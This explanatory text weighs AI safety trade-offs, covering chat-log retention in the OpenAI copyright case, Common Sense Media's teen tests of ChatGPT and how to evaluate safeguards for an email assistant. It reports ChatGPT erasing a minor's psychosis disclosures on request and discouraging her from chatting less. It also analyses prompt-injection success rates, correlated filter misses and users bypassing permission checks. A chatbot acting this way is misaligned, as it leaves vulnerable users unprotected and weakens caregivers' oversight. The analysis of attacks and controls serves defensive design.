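A company needs chat records to detect harm that develops over weeks, check whether an alert was justified, and investigate after a death. These records may also contain a user's most private thoughts. Reviewers who read the records to protect users also intrude on their privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action alleging that outside companies read millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent.

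A court can also require a company to keep records that it promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and in 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order suspended these deletions for most consumer accounts and for many businesses using OpenAI's API. It did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations.

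*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York on October 9, ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving output from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named. OpenAI says the saved data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team can access it.

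The Ukrainian article *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Sizov, 2026) reports that, in the continuing dispute over chat logs, the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million chats and OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million. OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, reportedly with so much blacked out that the court called it unusable. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting logs. A company in this position can face complaints from its users if it keeps conversations and from its opponents in court if it deletes them.

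Keeping no chat logs is safest for users' privacy, but without records a chatbot can't detect a user's slow decline. One compromise is to delete ordinary chats quickly and keep only flagged passages for longer, in a separate system that few people can access. However, the flagged passages would be the most sensitive ones, and a court could still demand them.

Deletion requests raise the same conflict. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, a test user posing as a 13-year-old described symptoms of psychosis, then said she had been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory and recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media counts this as a failure because OpenAI's rules forbid helping a minor hide symptoms from a caregiver. Honouring the request would usually be right if the user were an adult.

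### What warnings and break reminders change

OpenAI promised teenagers reminders to take breaks. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared in chats of more than 150 messages, which took about an hour and a half. Testers who sent almost 400 prompts across several chats over three hours saw none. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than the total time a person spends chatting, so users can avoid them by starting a new chat.

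These figures measure how often the product displays a reminder, not whether users stop. We can't infer that from the testers' behaviour because they were following a script. A company could test it by showing reminders to a random half of consenting users and comparing how long the two groups continue, whether they return later that night and how they feel afterwards.

When a tester asked ChatGPT to do a homework assignment, a reminder suggesting its tutoring mode appeared in 91% of runs. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. A real teenager might accept the suggestion, but the reminder doesn't stop ChatGPT from doing the assignment for one who ignores it.

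Quiet Hours, a limit enforced by software, did better. Parents can set times when the app shuts down, and testers could get around this only by changing the device's time zone. Parents can also set Study Hours, which starts new chats in the tutoring mode by adding a short prefix to each message. The teenager can delete the prefix, and testers who did so got every assignment done.

Verbal disclaimers can also conflict with the rest of a chatbot's behavior. When asked directly, ChatGPT says it has no feelings. But when a tester said friends thought she talked to it too much, it told her, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Changing that reply would probably help a lonely teenager more than another notice that she is talking to software.

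### Protection, privacy and adult choice

The case for strong protection is that some of these harms are irreversible, and that a child or a person in crisis may be unable to judge the danger. Fowler and Common Sense Media want ChatGPT restricted to adults until OpenAI demonstrates that its protections work. This would spare teenagers the failures found in the tests, but it would also deprive them of advice that clinicians often judged sound. It would also require stricter age checks, which would mean collecting more identity documents.

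Privacy advocates object that age checks burden all users to find a minority. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls mandatory age verification a "censorship and surveillance nightmare" in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*. The Discord breach supports the group's warning about storing users' data, but it doesn't settle whether all age checks are unjustified, since a company can collect less data and delete it sooner.

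The argument for adult choice is that adults should be free to read upsetting material, confide in software or decline help without explaining themselves. This argument is weakest during an acute crisis, when a person may want something they would reject a week later. Naming a contact in advance partly solves this problem, because it lets the person decide while they are well.

A builder can ease all three conflicts by relying less on knowing who the user is. For every user, the product can refuse to describe methods of self-harm, name a local helpline and avoid claiming to have feelings, since these measures barely inconvenience most adults. A mistaken guess about age then matters less. The builder can reserve identity checks for features that would be seriously harmful to children, and first ask whether those features justify storing users' identity documents.

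## Testing whether the whole design has moved a risk elsewhere

Discord's process for age appeals exposed users' identity documents to hackers. Testing the accuracy of the age checks would not have revealed this danger; someone had to ask what the new process would store and who could access it. The builder of an email assistant can ask the same questions about every control, before adding it and again once people are using it.

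### A procedure for each proposed control

Suppose a company wants a filter that checks outgoing emails for confidential data, and an outside supplier will run it. The builder would take eight steps:

1. Name the target harm precisely enough to test for it. Here, the harm is that an invented account number, planted in a test mailbox, reaches an outside address.
2. Record every measure before adding the filter, including completed tasks, successful attacks of each kind, false positives, approvals, delay, cost and personal data in the logs.
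3. List the new component and everything it can access. This filter reads all outgoing mail and its supplier may keep copies, so a break-in at the supplier could expose the company's correspondence.
4. Ask who inherits the work or the harm. Support staff will have to release wrongly blocked emails, and the legal department will probably wait for them most often, because its ordinary mail looks confidential.
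5. Decide what happens to an email if the filter can't run.
6. Rerun every test, including those that seem to have nothing to do with leaks, in case the filter has side effects like those that Meng and colleagues found in altered models.
7. After release, look for workarounds, for instance by counting how often someone sends a blocked text from the ordinary mail program instead.
8. Set a condition for removing the filter and a date for checking it. The company might remove the filter after three months unless it has caught planted numbers that the other controls missed.

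Workarounds are common enough that builders should expect them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

A count of blocked actions is not enough for the removal condition. Someone also has to read a sample of the blocks and decide which ones prevented harm. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions in auto mode included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective, but a filter that blocked only harmless actions could produce the same figure.

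### Failing open or closed

A control fails closed if the application refuses an action the control can't check, and fails open if the action goes ahead. The builder should find out which a product does by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails software, a check that can't run counts as not triggered by default, so the request continues. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe" and the stricter option "Fail-Secure". With the default, a typo in the name of a filter's model could switch off the filter without any user noticing.

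Whether to block or allow a request that a safeguard can't assess depends on which mistake does more damage. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding agents from leaking data, blocks a prompt if its classifier takes more than ten seconds or returns an unreadable answer. Its developers reason that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer. *BACGUARD* (2026), which checks access to web applications, by default allows requests to parts of an application that it doesn't recognise, because blocking them could break harmless functions.

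Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested both failing closed and failing open. The product in the study decides whether an agent's tool call may run, and saves each decision in a database before answering. Shaw repeatedly crashed the database for 20 seconds while agents were making calls. When the product was set to fail closed, the agents lost 199 of 2,183 calls, but none ran without recorded permission. When it was set to fail open, all 1,888 calls ran, including 62 unchecked calls, though the software left a marker for each of those. The product fails open by default.

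Saving every decision first also slows the product down. On Shaw's laptop, it took about 45% of the server's time per decision when traffic was light. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. That is enough for one person's email assistant but might not be for a large company's agents. With a faster database setting, crashes erased seven decisions that agents had already received, and the log still passed its check for tampering. To find such gaps, a builder has to compare the log with the agent's record of the decisions it received.

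A builder can also choose a slower fallback. When auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code starts the session in manual mode, where the user approves actions. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage system that tells staff to assess the patient themselves if its model can't. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a safeguard for robots, refuses ordinary actions when its checks fail but can still allow a few emergency ones, such as stopping or calling for help. These fallbacks shift work to people, so they protect users only if enough people are available and can do it well.

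Failing closed can also make a control look better than it is. Yang and colleagues sent the requests recorded from Claude Code's automatic reviewer to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. The new model refused all 197 requests for a second, more careful review, and Claude Code blocks an action if its reviewer gives no verdict. Missed out-of-scope actions fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but wrongly blocked actions rose from 23 to 134 of 224. A builder who measured only misses would have mistaken the refusals for an improvement.

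### Why layers do not simply multiply

Builders often add a second filter because they expect the miss rates to multiply. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, the two together would miss 1% (10% × 10%). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this holds only if the layers fail independently. That assumption can greatly affect the estimated risk. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), independent safeguards would reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion.

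Suppose attackers send 1,000 hostile emails, and each filter misses 100 of them.

| How the misses overlap | Attacks that both filters miss | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 10 | 1% |
| Half of the second filter's misses are also the first's | 50 | 5% |
| Both filters miss the same emails | 100 | 10% |

In the last row, the second filter adds delay and false positives but no protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that check the same input:

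share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if their errors are independent. For two filters that each miss 10%, the formula reduces to 1% + ρ × 9%, so a correlation of about 0.44 raises the rate at which both miss from 1% to 5%.

Real filters can overlap about that much. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) tested four LLM judges and a set of 174 text-matching rules on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two of the judges each missed 59 actions (10.5%). If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 6 of the same actions, but both missed 29. Using judges from different companies helped little. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 7, close to the 8 expected if their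 errors were independent.

This favours combining different kinds of control, but the rules were sometimes weak. They missed 52.9% of harmful actions in one set covering cloud services and other areas they were not written for. On another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the rules and judges made many of the same errors. Yang also did not test attackers who adapted to the controls, and such an attacker could design an action to pass both the rules and the judges.

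Improving one layer may not improve the whole system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the miss rate of the rules alone fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the combined system caught no additional actions, because the judges had already caught the ones the new rules caught. A builder who had set a removal condition would drop the new rules, or at least stop counting them as protection.

The result also depends on whether harmful actions sent to a person for review count as caught. One judge sent 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is reasonable only if someone is available to review the actions and will recognise the danger.

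False positives accumulate across filters, as they do across an agent's steps, even when the misses overlap. If two filters each wrongly block 5% of harmless emails, and their errors are independent, together they block:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

Five such filters would block 22.6%. The total is lower when the filters wrongly block the same emails. If half of the second filter's false positives were also blocked by the first, the two filters would block 7.5%.

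Even this calculation can be too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around older, weakly protected models and tested them on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Based on the safeguards' individual results, the full system should have refused 60% of these prompts, but it refused 83%. One possible reason is that some safeguards change the text that later ones receive. The figures probably don't apply to current products, but a builder should test the assembled system instead of calculating its performance from separate tests.

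### Function calling and the Model Context Protocol

Changing how an assistant connects to its tools can also move a risk. With function calling, which the email assistant has used so far, the application's own code runs each tool call the model requests. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), separate servers run the tools, and the agent communicates with them in a standard format. This creates a boundary between the agent and its tools, but it also adds a connection that the builder has to secure.

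Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Bridging AI and Software Security*. They built financial and healthcare agents with equivalent tools and default security settings, and ran 3,250 attack scenarios across seven models. Some attacks targeted the model, as prompt injection does, and others targeted the surrounding software. A language model judged the results and agreed well with human experts on a sample of 300.

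| Attacks | Success with function calling | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
| Aimed at the model | 59% | 68.28% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

Gasmi and colleagues conclude that standardising the connection "redistributes rather than eliminates security risks". MCP's separate servers made the software harder to attack, but the model received more outside context, which gave attackers more ways to influence it. Neither design stopped multi-stage attacks, and the longest of these succeeded 91 to 96% of the time.

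Function calling may be safer for some products, even though MCP has the better overall score. The overall figures are almost exactly the average of the two classes of attack, which treats them as equally common. If fewer than about 23% of attacks targeted the software, attacks would succeed less often against function calling. Most people who attack an email assistant can only send it text, so its builder should give more weight to the second row.

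The study tested models that are now old, and it contains an inconsistency. One part gives success rates for simple attacks of 56% with function calling and 60% with MCP, but another gives 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. The large difference for attacks on software is more convincing than the smaller one for attacks on the model. A builder considering a switch should test the actual product against both kinds of attack.

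### Four versions of the email assistant

Suppose the builder is choosing between four versions of the assistant. The first, the open agent, acts without asking. In the second, the user approves every action that sends, moves or deletes something. In the third, another model reviews those actions and asks the user only after it has blocked actions repeatedly. The fourth separates untrusted data from the planner, as CaMeL does.

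The figures below are invented, except that the second and third attack rates use catch rates from Anthropic's approval study. An attack succeeds if it makes the assistant do something the user didn't ask for.

| Version | Tasks completed per 100 | Approvals per 100 tasks | Attacks that succeed | Who bears the remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agent | 85 | 0 | 20% | The user and the people whose messages are in her mailbox |
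| Approval of every action | 80 | 150 | 17% | The same people, and the user may get the blame for approving |
| Automatic review | 83 | 4 | 2% | The same people, and other customers if an attack fools the reviewer they share |
| Separated untrusted data | 76 | 15 | 1% | The same people, mainly when a policy or label is wrong |

With the study's catch rates of 13.6% for people and 89% for auto mode, the calculations are:

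- approval of every action = 20% × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 17%
- automatic review = 20% × (1 − 0.89) ≈ 2%

The fourth version's drop in completed tasks, which is an invented figure, is slightly larger than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. All four versions can still send false information from a hostile email, and the table doesn't include those cases.

The catch rates may not transfer to email. The study used obviously dangerous coding commands, whereas a hostile email might produce a reply that looks routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or the classifier lacks context, both of which are common in email.

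The calculation for automatic review also assumes that the two layers fail independently. The 20% of attacks that succeed against the open agent have already got past one language model, so they may be unusually likely to get past another. If automatic review missed 67% of these, the rate Yang and colleagues measured for vague requests, 13% of all attacks would succeed instead of 2%.

People might also catch more attacks than the testers did. If they caught about 60% of attacks, the share of unrequested actions that people blocked in Yan's study, the second version would leave 8%, which is better than automatic review at its worst. Which version is better therefore depends on catch rates that the builder has to measure on the assistant's own actions.

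### Choosing for a private user and for a hospital

Suppose a private user gives the assistant 1,000 tasks a year and receives five hostile emails. She would suffer about one successful attack a year with the open agent, but only one every nine years with automatic review. The review would also leave 20 more tasks unfinished and require 40 more approvals a year. If she spends two minutes doing each unfinished task by hand and ten seconds on each approval, that adds up to about 47 minutes a year, which seems well worth spending to prevent most of the attacks.

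If she moved from automatic review to separated data, she would lose another 70 tasks and have to handle another 110 approvals a year, which together would take about 158 minutes. This would prevent 0.06 attacks a year, so she would spend about 44 hours for each attack prevented. Automatic review is therefore the better choice for most private users, provided the assistant can't open messages from the bank or password resets, where one attack could do much more harm. But if the reviewer missed 67% of attacks, she would spend only about four hours for each attack prevented by separating the data, and would have a good reason to switch.

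A hospital with 2,000 such mailboxes would have 2,000 times as many attacks and lost tasks, so it would still lose about 44 hours for each attack prevented. The hospital should still choose separated data because a successful attack could expose medical records or cancel an urgent appointment. This would harm patients, who didn't choose the assistant and can't check its work. A hospital can also employ people to maintain the policies, which a private user probably can't.

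Even with separated data, about 100 of the hospital's 10,000 hostile emails would succeed each year in this example. The hospital should also stop the assistant from sending records outside the hospital or changing appointments. Staff should see the original message beside any summary, because a false time or dose could still appear in the summary. The assistant should fail closed, but urgent messages should still reach someone on duty unchanged. The hospital needs to practise this fallback, since an outage may come when staff are busiest.

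### When to remove a feature

A builder should remove a feature if its worst result would be unacceptable even with every control working as well as it did in tests. For this reason, KinyaMed's developers removed a fallback that sorted patients by keywords when no model was available. In a test, it sent most critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers didn't keep the test script, so they can't reproduce the exact rates. They judged a dangerously wrong classifier to be worse than none, because staff don't reassess patients the system has already assessed.

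A less dangerous feature may also be worth removing if its controls take more work than it saves. Suppose letting the email assistant forward messages to new addresses saves a department 40 minutes a month. If employees spend 30 of those minutes approving the messages and support staff spend another 20 releasing wrongly blocked ones, the feature adds ten minutes of work overall, even if it never causes harm. Another filter would add more work and give one more component access to the mail.

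Removing a feature can lead users to find workarounds too, so the builder should run the same tests afterwards. Employees who can no longer ask the assistant to forward messages might set up automatic forwarding in their mail program, where none of the assistant's controls apply. The company can check for new forwarding rules in the month after the change. If it finds many, an administrator could let the assistant forward mail to a short list of approved addresses, such as the company's accountant.
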